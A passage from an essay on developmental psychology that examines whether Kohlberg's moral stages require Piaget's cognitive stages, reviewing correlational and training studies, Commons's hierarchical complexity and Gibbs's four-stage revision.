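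The claim does not specify how a person gets from the cognitive stage to the moral one or how long that takes, and it is compatible with some people never reaching the moral stage.

### Piaget's own view

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child*, Piaget wrote, "Logic is the morality of thought just as morality is the logic of action." He thought both grow out of cooperation between equals, and that neither is the foundation of the other.

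His reasoning starts from arguments between children. Neither child has authority over the other, so each has to give reasons the other will accept, stick to what she said earlier, and use words in the same sense throughout. These are rules of logic, but breaking them is also unfair to the other child. Children therefore learn to avoid contradicting themselves and to keep their word in the same disputes.

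Piaget later pointed out that "cooperation" means operating together. He considered whether children cooperate because they have become logical or become logical because they cooperate, and he decided this was a false choice. A child who can see that two relations balance has reached an equilibrium in thought, and a child who can see that two people's claims balance has reached the same equilibrium in dealing with others.

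According to Macmillan, the morality of constraint is most typical of children who have not yet reached concrete operations. This timing fits equally well with Kohlberg's view that logic sets a limit on morality and Piaget's view that the two come from the same source.

Kohlberg and Piaget would disagree about children whose logic and moral reasoning are at different levels. Kohlberg's view allows a child's logic to be ahead of her moral reasoning but never behind it, while on Piaget's view either could develop first. A child with many friends and little schooling might learn to be fair before she could explain why pouring water into a different glass doesn't change the amount. Piaget would also expect a child who rarely gets to argue with equals to fall behind in both, whereas Kohlberg could accept that her logic was normal.

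Kohlberg was therefore adding something to Piaget's theory. An EBSCO overview quotes Narvaez's remark that some people think Kohlberg was "more Piagetian than Piaget". That seems right about stages, at least, because Piaget warned that the facts form a continuum and that he divided children into stages for convenience of exposition. If the divisions are partly for convenience, it is hard to say exactly where a ceiling should be.

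### Hierarchical complexity

Michael Commons, an American psychologist, proposed ranking tasks by hierarchical complexity, a measure that does not depend on Piaget's descriptions. A task belongs to a higher order than another if doing it means organising two or more actions of the order below in a non-arbitrary way.

The sum 3 x (9 + 2) is a simple example. A child who can add and multiply has both of the actions it requires. But if she works through the numbers from left to right and ignores the brackets, she gets 27 and then 29, which is wrong. She has to add first, or else multiply both numbers by 3 and add the results:

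3 x (9 + 2) = (3 x 9) + (3 x 2) = 27 + 6 = 33

Knowing how to combine the two actions is a skill one order above adding and multiplying. The sum 3 + 9 + 2 also takes two steps, but the child can do them in any order and get 14. Adding a hundred more numbers would make the sum longer but not more complex in Commons's sense.

The same rule can be applied again and again, so the orders need not stop where Piaget's stages do. Four of them matter here. At the abstract order, a person forms general ideas from particular cases. At the formal order, they connect these ideas using logic or evidence, as in "if this, then that". At the systematic order, they combine many of these connections into a system, and at the metasystematic order, they compare whole systems. Psychologists call the last two orders postformal because they come after formal operations.

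In *Society and the Highest Stages of Moral Development*, Sonnert and Commons (1994) held that Kohlberg's stages are grounded in cognitive functioning and that reasoning about justice becomes more complex and more inclusive at each stage. But they matched the stages to Commons's orders, and their alignment differs from Kohlberg's own. In the table, Stage 3/4 is the transition between Stages 3 and 4.

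| Moral stage | Colby and Kohlberg | Sonnert and Commons |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Beginning formal operations | Abstract |
| 3/4 | No separate row | Formal |
| 4 | Early basic formal operations | Systematic |
| 5 | Consolidated formal operations | Metasystematic |

Heinz's case roughly illustrates the right-hand column. "A good husband" is an abstract idea, drawn from many things particular husbands do, and a Stage 3 thinker can use it to approve of the theft. Someone at Stage 3/4 might add that if people steal whenever they have a good motive, shopkeepers will stop trusting their customers. A Stage 4 thinker relates this to the purposes of courts, police and property laws, and judges the theft by its effect on all of them. At Stage 5, a person compares the legal system with a system of individual rights and looks for a principle that could settle conflicts between them.

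Kohlberg's and Commons's alignments are closer at Stage 3 than their labels suggest, because Commons's abstract order covers roughly the early part of what Piaget called formal operations. From Stage 4 upwards, the alignments differ in substance. Kohlberg thought that partial formal operations already allow a person to see a set of related variables as a system, while Commons thought this required the order after formal operations.

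It isn't clear who is right. An adolescent can solve the pendulum problem by changing one variable at a time, though Piaget thought that solving it takes an organised system of operations. The problem doesn't require her to understand variables that all affect one another, as the parts of a society do. She could be very good at isolating the effect of string length and still be unable to work out what widespread theft would do to a town.

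If Kohlberg's alignment is correct, a seventeen-year-old who has fully mastered formal operations has all the logic she needs for Stage 5. If she is still at Stage 3, she must lack something else, perhaps experience of responsibility or of serious moral disagreement. If Sonnert and Commons are correct, she may also lack two further orders of thinking, and no amount of moral experience would get her to Stage 4 until she had acquired the first.

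Their alignment offers a simple explanation for why Stage 4 came so late in Kohlberg's sample and Stage 5 stayed rare, but Kohlberg could also explain these facts by the experiences of adult life. To decide between the explanations, researchers need to test postformal thinking separately from moral judgment. *Postformal and Postconventional Reasoning in Educationally Advanced Adults* used a moral reasoning questionnaire and a set of cognitive tasks from Commons's group to test 100 secondary school teachers. The aim was to find out whether Stage 5 is a "hard stage", Kohlberg's term for one that fully meets Piaget's conditions. John Gibbs, whose revision of Kohlberg keeps closer to Piaget, rejects the idea of stages above formal operations.

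### A finding or a matter of definition?

Some of the correspondence is true by definition. A scorer puts an answer at Stage 3 only if it appeals to a viewpoint that both sides could share. If forming such a viewpoint takes hypothetical reasoning, then anyone who sincerely gives a Stage 3 answer can reason hypothetically, at least about people. Researchers could not find a counterexample by experiment, any more than they could find a child who works out 3 x (9 + 2) by the rule above but can't add.

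Commons's alignment is more a matter of definition than Kohlberg's, because he defined each order by what it organises. If Stage 4 answers are systematic in his sense, people who give them must be able to handle formal relations. Someone still has to read the answers to find out whether they are systematic. Raters trained in Kohlberg's scoring and raters trained in Commons's tend to score the same interviews within one order of each other, which gives the alignment some support. But both groups are reading the same words, so their agreement doesn't show whether a person acquired the logic before the moral judgment.

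Whether the moral and cognitive stages correspond becomes an empirical question when researchers measure the cognitive stage with tasks involving glasses of water, pendulums or scales. By definition, a person at Stage 3 need not be able to isolate a variable in physics in order to imagine being the druggist. Kohlberg expected the two abilities to go together because he agreed with Piaget that a stage is an organised whole. The correspondence can therefore be no more secure than that assumption, for which the evidence is mixed even within moral judgment.

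Suppose someone reasons well at Stage 3 but fails the pendulum problem. A defender of the theory can reply that the person has formal operations and just isn't used to physics. That may well be true in some cases, but if defenders always gave this reply, they would be inferring the cognitive stage from the moral answers, and the theory would again be true by definition.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* says that researchers in this field use concepts from moral philosophy to define the categories for identifying and scoring answers. Kohlberg was also looking for stages like Piaget's, and he revised his definitions as he went. Because both influences shaped the scoring, his stages were likely to resemble Piaget's to some extent, whatever the children said.

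Minnameier makes nearly the opposite complaint. Kohlberg wrote that hard stages need "precision in their articulation of a structural logic", but Minnameier thinks he never supplied it. Kohlberg described each stage and said which cognitive stage it resembled, but he did not show how the problems of one stage lead to the next. If Minnameier is right, the pairings don't follow strictly from the definitions and rest partly on analogies. The analogy is very good at Stage 2 but doubtful at Stage 5.

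In his own attempt at a full derivation, he required each stage to resolve a contradiction in the one before, and arrived at 27 stages. He says he did not get them by ordering data. Children may or may not go through them. A derivation of this kind can show that one way of reasoning is built out of another, but researchers would still have to follow children to find out whether they acquire the logic first.

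## Do the cognitive stages come first in the evidence?

Psychologists in Piaget's tradition long took it almost for granted that logical thinking develops before moral thinking. In 1932 Piaget described the two as growing together, but Czyżowska's Polish review, *O związkach między rozwojem poznawczym i rozumowaniem moralnym* (2013), reports that by 1950 he expected changes to appear first in logic and only later in social and moral thought. Rowe's master's thesis, *Ego Identity Status, Formal Operations, and Moral Development*, called this close to an a priori assumption and criticized Piaget for never collecting data on it. Collecting such data requires testing the same people's logic and moral reasoning separately.

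### What the claim predicts

Suppose a researcher tests 100 twelve-year-olds for moral Stage 3 and for beginning formal operations, which Kohlberg thought Stage 3 requires. She might get these results, which are invented:

| | Has reached moral Stage 3 | Has not reached moral Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shows beginning formal operations | 20 | 40 |
| Does not show them | 0 | 40 |

Kohlberg's claim is about the cell with the zero, because nobody should reach the moral stage without the logic. In practice, scoring mistakes will put a few children there, so we should expect the cell to be nearly empty. The forty children who have the logic but not the moral stage are consistent with his claim.

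A correlation can't establish that the cognitive stage comes first. In the table, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. In another invented group of 100 children, forty have both the logic and the moral stage, forty have neither, ten have only the logic and ten have only the moral stage. The correlation is higher, at 0.60, but this group contradicts Kohlberg because a fifth of the children at Stage 3 got there without the logic.

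An empty cell also means little if it would probably have been empty anyway. In the first group, 40 percent of the children lack the logic. If logic had nothing to do with morality, about eight of the twenty children at Stage 3 should lack it too, so finding none is good evidence that the two are related. If only two children had reached Stage 3, both would have the logic more than a third of the time by chance.

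The cell with the forty children helps distinguish Kohlberg's view from Piaget's, because it should also be nearly empty if logic and moral reasoning simply develop together.

Even a convincing empty cell doesn't show that logic makes the moral stage possible. Hardly any child learns algebra before losing a first milk tooth, but losing the tooth doesn't make algebra possible. To rule out this sort of coincidence, researchers have to try to move people up a moral stage and see whether those without the logic fail to advance.

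### The lower stages

The earliest studies established little more than a correlation. Lee found one in 1971, but as Czyżowska points out, her results could not show whether cognitive development was necessary for moral development. *The Relationship Between Moral Judgment, Causal Reasoning and General Reasoning* (Brooks-Walsh and Sullivan, 1973) linked the rise in moral judgment scores with age to general cognitive growth. Kohlberg would expect this, but most abilities improve during childhood, so two that had no influence on each other would still correlate in a group that included both six-year-olds and twelve-year-olds.

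Rowe describes two studies of children around the transition to concrete operations, by Colby in 1972 and Krebs in 1974, that both found a strong relationship between logical and moral development. Krebs's results suggested that the two match more closely at this age than once formal operations begin. The looser match at later ages fits Kohlberg's claim, since people can then have the logic without applying it to moral questions. The close match at the earlier age fits Piaget's view at least as well as Kohlberg's, because few children's logic is ahead of their moral development.

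Smith (1978), in *Moral Reasoning*, tested logic, role-taking and moral reasoning in 100 children aged eight to fourteen. All three correlated, and well-established concrete operations were clearly associated with moral Stage 2. She found some evidence that children develop the logic first, then the role-taking, then the moral reasoning. Many of the children scored high on logic and some showed formal operations, but only five reached moral Stage 3, and those five still used some Stage 2 reasoning.

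So a child can clearly have the logic and still reason at Stage 2. It is harder to judge from five children whether the logic is necessary. Suppose all five had the logic that Stage 3 requires. If three-quarters of the whole sample had it too, luck alone would produce this result nearly a quarter of the time. If only a quarter of the sample had it, luck would do so less than once in a thousand times. The number of children who reach a moral stage therefore matters as much as the size of the sample.

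Smith suggested that the children's moral reasoning might "catch up" with their logic later. A researcher could check this only by testing the same children again. She also pointed out that if Stage 3 requires the beginnings of formal operations, schools may have to leave some moral education until the secondary years.

The evidence on perspective-taking is less clear. In *The relationship among the cognitive, role-taking, and moral development abilities*, Kenney (1980) set out the order that Kohlberg's theory requires, with logic first, then role-taking, then moral judgment. He relied on research that Selman published in 1971 for the link between role-taking and moral judgment. Smith's results tend to agree.

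But *Moral Development and its Relation to Perspective Taking Ability* compares children aged five to six, eight to nine and eleven to twelve, and reports that moral development and perspective-taking were related only in the youngest group. Both improved with age. According to the abstract, perspective-taking matters most at the beginning of moral development.

Even if perspective-taking is necessary for the next moral stage, it won't predict who reaches that stage once every child in the group has enough of it. This could explain the missing relationship among the older children if one basic skill were enough for all of moral development. But Kohlberg thought that each moral stage needs a new level of perspective-taking, and by Selman's ages some eleven-year-olds should have Level 3 while others are still at Level 2, so the theory predicts a relationship in that group. Either the tasks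 were too easy to separate the older children, or perspective-taking matters less at those ages than Kohlberg believed.

### The higher stages

Tomlinson-Keasey and Keasey tested the higher stages in 1974. Czyżowska reports that they took formal operations to be a prerequisite for postconventional reasoning. They also found that changes in moral reasoning lagged behind changes in logical reasoning. Other researchers had found similar delays before children applied new logical abilities in other areas, including role-taking and the understanding of humour.

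Rowe looked for the same prerequisite in 26 people, 20 of them male. He also assessed their sense of identity, using categories that the psychologist James Marcia had drawn from Erik Erikson's work on adolescence. Marcia asked whether a person had been through a period of serious doubt about beliefs and occupation, and whether they had since committed themselves. He called it identity achievement if they had done both, and foreclosure if they had committed themselves without such a period, often to their parents' values.

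Rowe expected people to need formal operations for both postconventional reasoning and identity achievement, because a person who can't imagine alternatives has little to doubt. His results supported both expectations. People with a more developed identity also tended to reason at higher moral stages.

The comparison with identity helps explain why someone with formal operations might not use them on moral questions. A young man in foreclosure may be able to work out what follows from a hypothesis about a pendulum, but he hasn't treated his parents' morality as a hypothesis. Rowe's sample is very small, however. If postconventional reasoning was as rare as Kohlberg estimated in 1976, the sample would have included at most two or three people who used it, and an empty cell would be weak evidence. The older scoring rules may have classified more people as postconventional. Rowe recommended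 following people over time.

Czyżowska adds two Polish studies, one by Mirski and Niemczyński in 1995 and one that she published in 2012. She concludes from them that people can't move to the higher moral stages without the matching development in logic. She sides firmly with Kohlberg, but her review doesn't report how many people had reached a higher moral stage without that development, or how many could have been such exceptions.

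Czyżowska's 2012 research also covered moral reasoning that starts from care and responsibility for others instead of from justice. Kohlberg had not built this kind of reasoning into his stages, and Carol Gilligan later argued that he had neglected it. Czyżowska found that logical development was an important factor in adults' reasoning about care as well, though she thought the question needed more research. If she is right, the link between moral reasoning and logic doesn't come only from Kohlberg's definition of morality as a way of balancing claims, which already looks rather like logic.

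### Trying to move people up a stage

Training experiments test more directly whether logic sets a limit on moral stage. The experimenter finds people at the same moral stage who differ in their logic, and lets them hear arguments from the stage above. For example, two groups of Stage 2 children, one with only concrete operations and the other with the beginnings of formal operations, might hear someone argue that Heinz should imagine himself in his wife's place. If Kohlberg is right, only children in the second group should advance to Stage 3, and some of them may not.

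Czyżowska reports three studies in which moral education affected only people who had already reached the cognitive stage that the next moral stage requires (Colby, 1973; Fritz, 1974; Faust and Arbuthnot, 1978). In 1979 Walker and Richards tried to stimulate moral change in people at different cognitive stages, and concluded that moral Stage 3 requires the beginnings of formal operations. In 1980 Walker treated perspective-taking as a prerequisite alongside logic.

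These results are harder to dismiss than a correlation because everyone started at the same moral stage, so the people with better logic weren't simply further along in everything. They may still have been better learners. A child with more advanced logic probably also has a larger vocabulary and follows long arguments more easily, and so would get more out of almost any lesson. One way to test this would be to teach both groups something new that needs only concrete operations. If they learned it equally well but still differed on the Stage 3 arguments, general ability would be a poor explanation for that difference.

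A 1980 training experiment with college students was much less favourable to Kohlberg. The students attended three weekly sessions. In the first and last, they took a test of concrete and formal operations and Rest's Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that infers moral development from how a person rates and ranks ready-made considerations about dilemmas. In the middle session, some students heard recorded arguments one stage above their own, some heard arguments at their own stage, and a control group filled in a personality scale.

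Logical and moral development were again strongly related, but the results did not support the idea that particular moral stages require particular cognitive stages. Two groups of students improved. Kohlberg would have expected improvement from those at Stage 3 who had the logic that Stage 4 requires, but not from those at Stage 4 who lacked the logic required to go further.

The experimenter suggested that both groups were at the early formal level and that people at this level are especially open to change. This is possible, since early formal operations are enough for Stage 4 in Kohlberg's scheme but not for Stage 5. But accepting it means giving up much of his claim, because it implies that gaining a new form of logic makes a person's moral thinking more open to change in general, whereas Kohlberg thought that each form of logic sets a limit at a specific stage.

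Another suggestion was that the tests had put some students in the wrong group, by overestimating their moral stage and underestimating their logic. The Defining Issues Test is quite likely to overestimate moral stage, because it supplies the arguments and, as Rest had found, people can prefer arguments that they don't fully understand. An interview would ask the student to explain. Still, defenders of Kohlberg who blame the tests for unfavourable results should be equally suspicious of the tests when the results support him.

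### How the tests affect the answer

There are many ways to test for formal operations, and a person may pass some and fail others. Inhelder and Piaget used fourteen physical experiments. Rowe chose two of them to test whether people could combine inversion and reciprocity in a single system, which he thought essential to moral reasoning, and whether they could list every possible combination of a set of factors, which he thought essential to identity. If a stage is an organised whole, it shouldn't matter much which of these abilities he measured.

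People's performance is uneven even at the earlier cognitive stages. Piaget found that when a piece of clay changes shape, children usually understand that the amount stays the same before they understand that the weight does. He called this kind of delay a *décalage*. A child can have concrete operations for one problem and lack them for another that seems to call for the same reasoning. A researcher who wants to compare logic with morality must therefore decide which problem to use as the test of a cognitive stage.

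The researcher must also choose a pass mark, and that choice can change how many of the same adolescents contradict Kohlberg. Suppose twenty adolescents at moral Stage 3 each try three formal tasks. Eight pass all three, six pass two, five pass one, and one fails them all. If having formal operations means passing all three, twelve of the twenty contradict Kohlberg. If it means passing at least two, six do. If one pass is enough, only one does, and the cell is nearly empty.

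There can be good reasons to choose a low pass mark. Suppose Kohlberg's claim is true, but one in five people who can reason formally fail the test, perhaps because they are tired or dislike physics. About four of every twenty people at Stage 3 would then wrongly appear to be exceptions. But a low mark also makes the claim less informative. If almost everyone passes, almost everyone at Stage 3 will pass too, whether or not formal reasoning and moral stage are connected. The fair procedure is to set the mark before looking at the moral scores. Training experiments provide a further check, because a mark that only removes exceptions from the table won't also predict who advances after training.

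This problem is worse for formal operations than for concrete ones. By Shayer's figures and Kohlberg's own estimate, a great many people lack full formal operations, so under a strict test some are bound to reason well about the Heinz dilemma but badly about pendulums. Researchers responded by dividing formal operations more finely. Rowe followed Colby in using three substages, and Colby and Kohlberg added the beginning level. These divisions may describe real steps, but each also gives researchers another possible cutoff to choose from.

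The lag that Tomlinson-Keasey and Keasey found is open to a similar doubt. A person who passes a logic task but does badly in a moral interview may have acquired the logic first, or the interview may be harder. The interview asks people to defend an opinion under questioning, while many tasks with physical objects can be solved partly by handling the objects. A harder logic test could shrink the lag or even reverse it.

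Perspective-taking is no easier to measure. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, tested preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders (average ages about five, eight and ten). The children heard stories about a boy who empties his toy box. Depending on the story, he does it to clean his room, out of curiosity or to make a mess, and he ends up either finding some money or breaking a lamp. His mother knows what he intended, what happened, or both. The children pointed to one of nine smiling or frowning faces to show how good or bad they thought the boy was, and then did the same for what his mother would think.

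This design tests separately whether a child understands that the mother may lack some of the information and that she may weigh the same information differently. Seventeen of the children allowed for both. The boy's intention made no difference to the verdict they expected from the mother if she didn't know about it. When she knew everything, they expected her to care more about the broken lamp, and less about his intention, than they did themselves.

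Another eleven children expected the mother to weigh things differently but didn't reliably allow for what she didn't know. The rest showed only a rudimentary grasp of her perspective, expecting her to be harsher. Dixon and Moore found a developmental progression across the three groups.

Selman's levels put these two achievements in the opposite order, with differences in information first. The eleven children in the middle group seem to have managed his later step without the earlier one, at least on this task. Selman's interview and these stories could therefore place the same child at different levels, and studies using them could reach different conclusions about whether perspective-taking comes before a moral stage.

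The stories also measure perspective-taking through questions that call for moral verdicts, so if the children's scores were correlated with their moral reasoning, part of the correlation would come from the similarity of the questions. Dixon and Moore also noticed that children of the same age differed a great deal and that averages hid this. Kohlberg's claim is about what each person can do, so average scores rising in the expected order don't test it.

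The method of scoring moral judgment can hide real exceptions to the theory or create false ones. As *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* points out, Kohlberg placed people by the justifications they could put into words, not by the pattern of their judgments. A child who grasps a Stage 3 reason but can't express it will score at Stage 2. If she also fails the logic task, she should count as an exception, but her interview score fits the theory. The Defining Issues Test is more likely to make the opposite mistake and count someone as an exception who merely likes the sound of an argument. Researchers would learn a lot from giving both measures to the same people and seeing whether the exceptions remain.

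The evidence supports Kohlberg's claim better at the lower stages than at the higher ones. The link between concrete operations and Stage 2 is the easiest to accept. Smith found it clearly, and a child's explanation of why the amount of water hasn't changed is easier to judge than a partial solution to the pendulum problem. It is less certain that concrete operations come before Stage 2, because the studies of younger children found the two closely matched. For Stage 3, there is support from both training studies and correlations, although "beginning" formal operations is a loose enough requirement that some apparent exceptions can be counted as meeting it.

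Researchers have good evidence that logic is not sufficient for the moral stages above Stage 3. It is much less clear whether logic is necessary for them. The college experiment contradicts Kohlberg's claim that it is, and so few people reason at Stage 5 that only a large study, or one that chose its participants carefully, would find more than a handful who could prove him wrong.

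## How did Gibbs revise Kohlberg to fit Piaget?

John Gibbs is an American psychologist who earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1972, while Kohlberg was teaching there, and later helped Kohlberg revise the scoring manual. He came to think that Kohlberg was right about the first four moral stages, but that the last two were not stages in Piaget's sense. If he was right, that would explain why researchers struggled to show which cognitive stage Stage 5 depends on.

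### Students who seemed to go backwards

In 1969 Kohlberg and Kramer reported that about a fifth of the college students in their sample had dropped sharply in moral stage since high school. These students had been among the most advanced in their high schools, mixing Stage 4 and Stage 5 reasoning, but in college they sounded like Stage 2. They had all recovered by age twenty-five.

In *An Analysis of Kohlberg's "Stage 4 ½" within an Enhanced Framework*, Minnameier (2001) discusses Roger, a twenty-year-old from that report. Roger would have stolen the drug, but he added that other people could judge Heinz only from their own values and interests, that the same went for the druggist, and that "a husband's duty is up to the husband to decide".

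Roger's answer understandably looked like Stage 2, since a Stage 2 child also thinks that Heinz and the druggist each have their own view and can't find a way to decide between them. But Roger was making a claim about moral judgments in general, including people's judgments of each other's judgments, while the child is talking only about two people in a story. It's hard to imagine a nine-year-old saying anything like what Roger said.

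If Roger had gone back to Stage 2, he would be a serious counterexample to Kohlberg's theory, because a later stage is supposed to absorb the earlier ones and can't disappear. In 1973 Kohlberg decided that students like him had not regressed and were instead at "Stage 4½", where a person has rejected conventional morality but hasn't yet found principles to replace it. He also decided that they had never reached Stage 5 at school. A sixteen-year-old can talk about human rights without ever having questioned whether they exist, and Kohlberg now counted such talk as an advanced form of conventional reasoning.

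Minnameier thinks this only moves the problem. Kohlberg had insisted that people jump from one complete structure to the next, which leaves no room for an intermediate stage. If one is possible, so is a "Stage 4¼". A transition should also be short and uncomfortable, but researchers found a fair number of adolescents in this one, who seemed to stay there for some time and to be rather sure of their views. The psychologist Elliot Turiel had argued in 1974 that such students were in conflict with themselves. Minnameier replies that only the person reading the interview sees a conflict. Roger's answer supports Minnameier, since Roger could say "I'd do it" without claiming that anybody else had to agree.

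Minnameier's own solution is to make Stage 4½ a full stage. He compares it to the thinking of the Sophists, the teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece, who noticed that different cities had different laws about the same matters. They concluded that laws are only the result of negotiation and that each citizen should argue for his own claims as well as he can. Minnameier denies that this made them egoists, because they knew that people depend on society and its laws. In his view, students like Roger have likewise understood the social order and then noticed that people could have arranged it differently.

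This is a good account of how Roger differs from a Stage 2 child. It is less convincing as evidence of a stage, because a student might pick up the same opinion from one term of philosophy and drop it the next year.

### How Stage 5 became rare

Kohlberg's second change, denying that schoolboys had reached Stage 5, had larger consequences. Anne Colby, Kohlberg, Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman applied the new scoring to the twenty-year study of the Chicago sample and published the results in 1983. Gibbs therefore helped produce some of the best evidence for Kohlberg's sequence and some of the evidence he used against its highest stages.

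Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook graph based on the study, shows Stages 1 and 2 falling sharply in early adolescence. Stage 3 rises and then falls, and Stage 4 rises steadily into young adulthood. Stage 5 increases but remains rare at every age. According to the caption, the participants came from a relatively high socioeconomic background, but Crain describes a mixture of middle- and lower-class families. If the caption is right, the rarity of Stage 5 is more striking, because these young men probably had better access to higher education than most.

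The scarcity comes partly from the scoring. Under the new rules, a person had to justify moral principles from a standpoint outside any existing society to reach Stage 5, which Kohlberg called a theory-defining level of discourse. Saying that life matters more than property was no longer enough.

Stage 6 was even harder to find among interviewees, so Kohlberg illustrated it with public figures. Snarey and Samuelson counted six lists of moral exemplars in his collected essays. Socrates and Martin Luther King each appear in five, and Abraham Lincoln in two. Kohlberg also wrote about a 32-year-old woman he called Joan, who looked after young people for a local judge. She let one of them escape to a better home in another state, gave her the bus fare, and lost her job for it. When discussing the Heinz dilemma, Joan considered each person's position in turn, as ideal role-taking requires.

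A moral stage that has to be illustrated with impressive people such as Socrates is different in kind from Piaget's stage of concrete operations, which he could find in any primary school.

### Why Gibbs kept only four stages

Gibbs criticised Kohlberg in a 1977 article in the *Harvard Educational Review* and proposed a "Piagetian revision" in *Human Development* in 1979. He asked which of the six moral stages had the features of a Piagetian stage. Besides fixed order and organised structure, he emphasised that people form Piagetian stages spontaneously and do so nearly everywhere.

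The conservation task shows what "spontaneously" means here. A child who says the water could be poured back is using reversibility, but she has never heard of it and couldn't describe it as a rule of thought. She worked it out by handling things, so nobody needed to teach it to her, and she uses it without thinking about it.

Gibbs thought that the first four moral stages develop in much the same way. Children learn about fair exchange by trading favours and toys. Adolescents with close friends begin to ask how they would feel in the other person's place, and people who take on jobs and responsibilities start to see what would happen if everyone ignored the rules. They don't need a theory of ethics for any of this, and most never have one. Their reasoning also develops in a consistent order, and researchers have found it in very different societies.

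Stages 5 and 6 look different, because people don't ordinarily reason from a position prior to society, and asking what could justify a moral rule takes deliberate effort. The answers Kohlberg scored at these stages also resemble particular philosophies. Stage 5 combines the social contract with some utilitarianism (the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall), and Stage 6 is close to the theories of Immanuel Kant and John Rawls. Individual philosophers worked out these theories over many years, and most people who hold them learned them from books and teachers.

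Gibbs's main point was that philosophical theorising about morality is a different level of discourse from moral judgment. For example, "You should keep your promise, because she is relying on you" is a moral judgment, while "Promises are binding because rational people would agree to a rule that makes them so" is a theory about such judgments. Two philosophers can disagree about the theory and still keep their promises to their friends for the same ordinary reasons.

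A sophisticated moral theory can also rest on a fairly simple morality. Thomas Hobbes argued in the seventeenth century that people should obey a ruler because each of them is safer that way. This reason is self-interest, much as it is at Stage 2. If someone can be advanced in moral philosophy but not in moral judgment, it is misleading to treat moral philosophy as the next stage of moral judgment after Stage 4.

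Piaget's theory offered a simpler explanation of when such theorising begins. Formal operations allow a person to think about thoughts as well as objects, so an adolescent who has them can start to examine her own morality without acquiring any further structure. Similarly, a student in a logic course learns to describe rules of reasoning she already uses, and we wouldn't say that she has reached a new cognitive stage.

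The argument about levels of discourse seems stronger than the argument from rarity. If a Piagetian stage has to be common, then Stage 4 is also in some doubt, since it came late in the Chicago sample and adults in isolated villages rarely reach it. Shayer's figures suggest that Piaget's formal operations might not qualify either, at least in early adolescence.

### The standard and existential phases

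In 1979 Gibbs divided development into two phases. The standard phase contains moral Stages 1 to 4 and the cognitive stages that support them. It is "standard" because people generally go through it, although not everyone completes it.

The existential phase can begin in adolescence or adulthood, when a person steps back from ordinary life and asks what it is for. Gibbs drew on existential psychology and on writers such as Erich Fromm, who thought humans are unusual in finding their own existence a problem. Someone in this phase may ask why they should be moral or what to commit themselves to. They may arrive at a philosophy like the ones Kohlberg described at Stages 5 and 6, a religious faith, or no settled answer. People don't do this in a fixed order, and some do little or none of it.

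People who enter the existential phase still use the reasoning of the standard phase. Roger could doubt that any duty is absolute and still repay a roommate's loan because the roommate trusted him.

On this account, Roger understood conventional morality well and had started to ask whether it had any foundation. He had not gone backwards, and he was not stuck halfway between two stages. He sounded like a Stage 2 child because both say there is no shared standard, but Roger had come to doubt a standard that the child hasn't yet found. The account also makes the students' recovery by twenty-five easy to understand, since people who raise these questions usually answer them somehow or stop worrying about them.

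I think that is a more natural reading of Roger than either Kohlberg's or Minnameier's, but it comes at a price.

Kohlberg at least predicted which stage such students would move to next. Gibbs's existential phase has no fixed order, so his account is compatible with almost any change in an adult's moral philosophy.

### Immature and mature judgment

Gibbs later reorganised the four remaining stages. Kohlberg had called Stages 3 and 4 "conventional", which suggests that most adults merely go along with their group. Gibbs thought this underrated these adults, because someone who treats others as she would want them to treat her has understood what morality is about, even if she never reads any philosophy. He therefore drew the main line between Stages 2 and 3, calling Stages 1 and 2 immature and Stages 3 and 4 mature. He built his account of moral judgment on this division in *Moral development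 and reality* (Gibbs, 2003).

| Stage | Gibbs's name for it | What the person goes by | The parallel in Piaget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (immature) | Centrations | Whatever stands out, such as the size of the damage or the power of an adult | Judging the water by its height alone |
| 2 (immature) | Exchanges | Returning favours and blows | Seeing that one change makes up for another |
| 3 (mature) | Mutualities | Treating others as one would want them to treat oneself | The move from returning a blow to asking what conduct both sides could keep up |
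| 4 (mature) | Systems | What institutions and a whole society need in order to work | Relating many variables to one another |

"Centration" is Piaget's word for fixing on one feature and ignoring the rest. It explains why young children fail the conservation task and why they think John is naughtier than Henry. They make the same mistake in both tasks, going by what is easiest to see, which makes this one of the more convincing parallels between the two theories.

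Without Stages 5 and 6, Gibbs needed another way to explain why some people defy a law or an authority on moral grounds. He drew on the work of Kohlberg and his colleagues, who had noticed that people at the same stage could give rather different answers and sorted these into Moral Type A and Moral Type B. Type A judgments depend on authority, fixed rules or practical advantage, while Type B judgments treat people as ends in themselves and apply to anyone in the same situation.

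Snarey and Samuelson explain that the researchers first thought of Types A and B as substages, but gave this up because people did not always move from A to B and the types did not form organised wholes. They then treated them as "ideal types", the sociologist Max Weber's term for descriptions of extremes that real cases only approach. A scorer considers each dilemma as a whole, using nine criteria drawn from Piaget and Kant, and classifies a person as Type B if two of the three dilemmas meet the standard.

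Gibbs took Type B as evidence that mature judgment already includes the ideals Kohlberg had reserved for the postconventional level. A person at Stage 3 can say that Heinz should save even a stranger, because the stranger's life matters as much as his wife's. That person is appealing to a universal ideal without needing a theory of rights.

Some evidence for this comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter told participants to give another person stronger and stronger electric shocks, which they didn't know were fake. Kohlberg had moral interviews from 26 students who took part. Of the Type B students, 86 percent refused to go on, whatever their stage, compared with 18 percent of those with an ambiguous type and none of the Type A students. If this is right, people did not need to reach Stage 5 to resist an authority. But the groups were so small that 86 percent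 could mean six people out of seven.

A six-year study that Snarey and Samuelson describe is also a problem for Gibbs. Type B became more common with age and at higher stages, and most people who changed type did so once, from A to B. But some went back to A, and both types appeared at every stage, including Stage 2. If Type B ideals belong to mature judgment, a Stage 2 child shouldn't have them. Perhaps the scorers read too much into some children's answers, or perhaps an ideal of equal respect can appear before a child fully understands reciprocity.

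### The Sociomoral Reflection Measure

Kohlberg's interview takes a long time to give and longer to score. In 1982 Gibbs and Keith Widaman published a written alternative, the Sociomoral Reflection Measure, which still used dilemmas. Ten years later Gibbs, Karen Basinger and Dick Fuller published a short form without dilemmas. It has eleven questions about how important it is to do things such as keep promises, tell the truth, save a life and obey the law. People answer each one with "very important", "important" or "not important", and then write down why.

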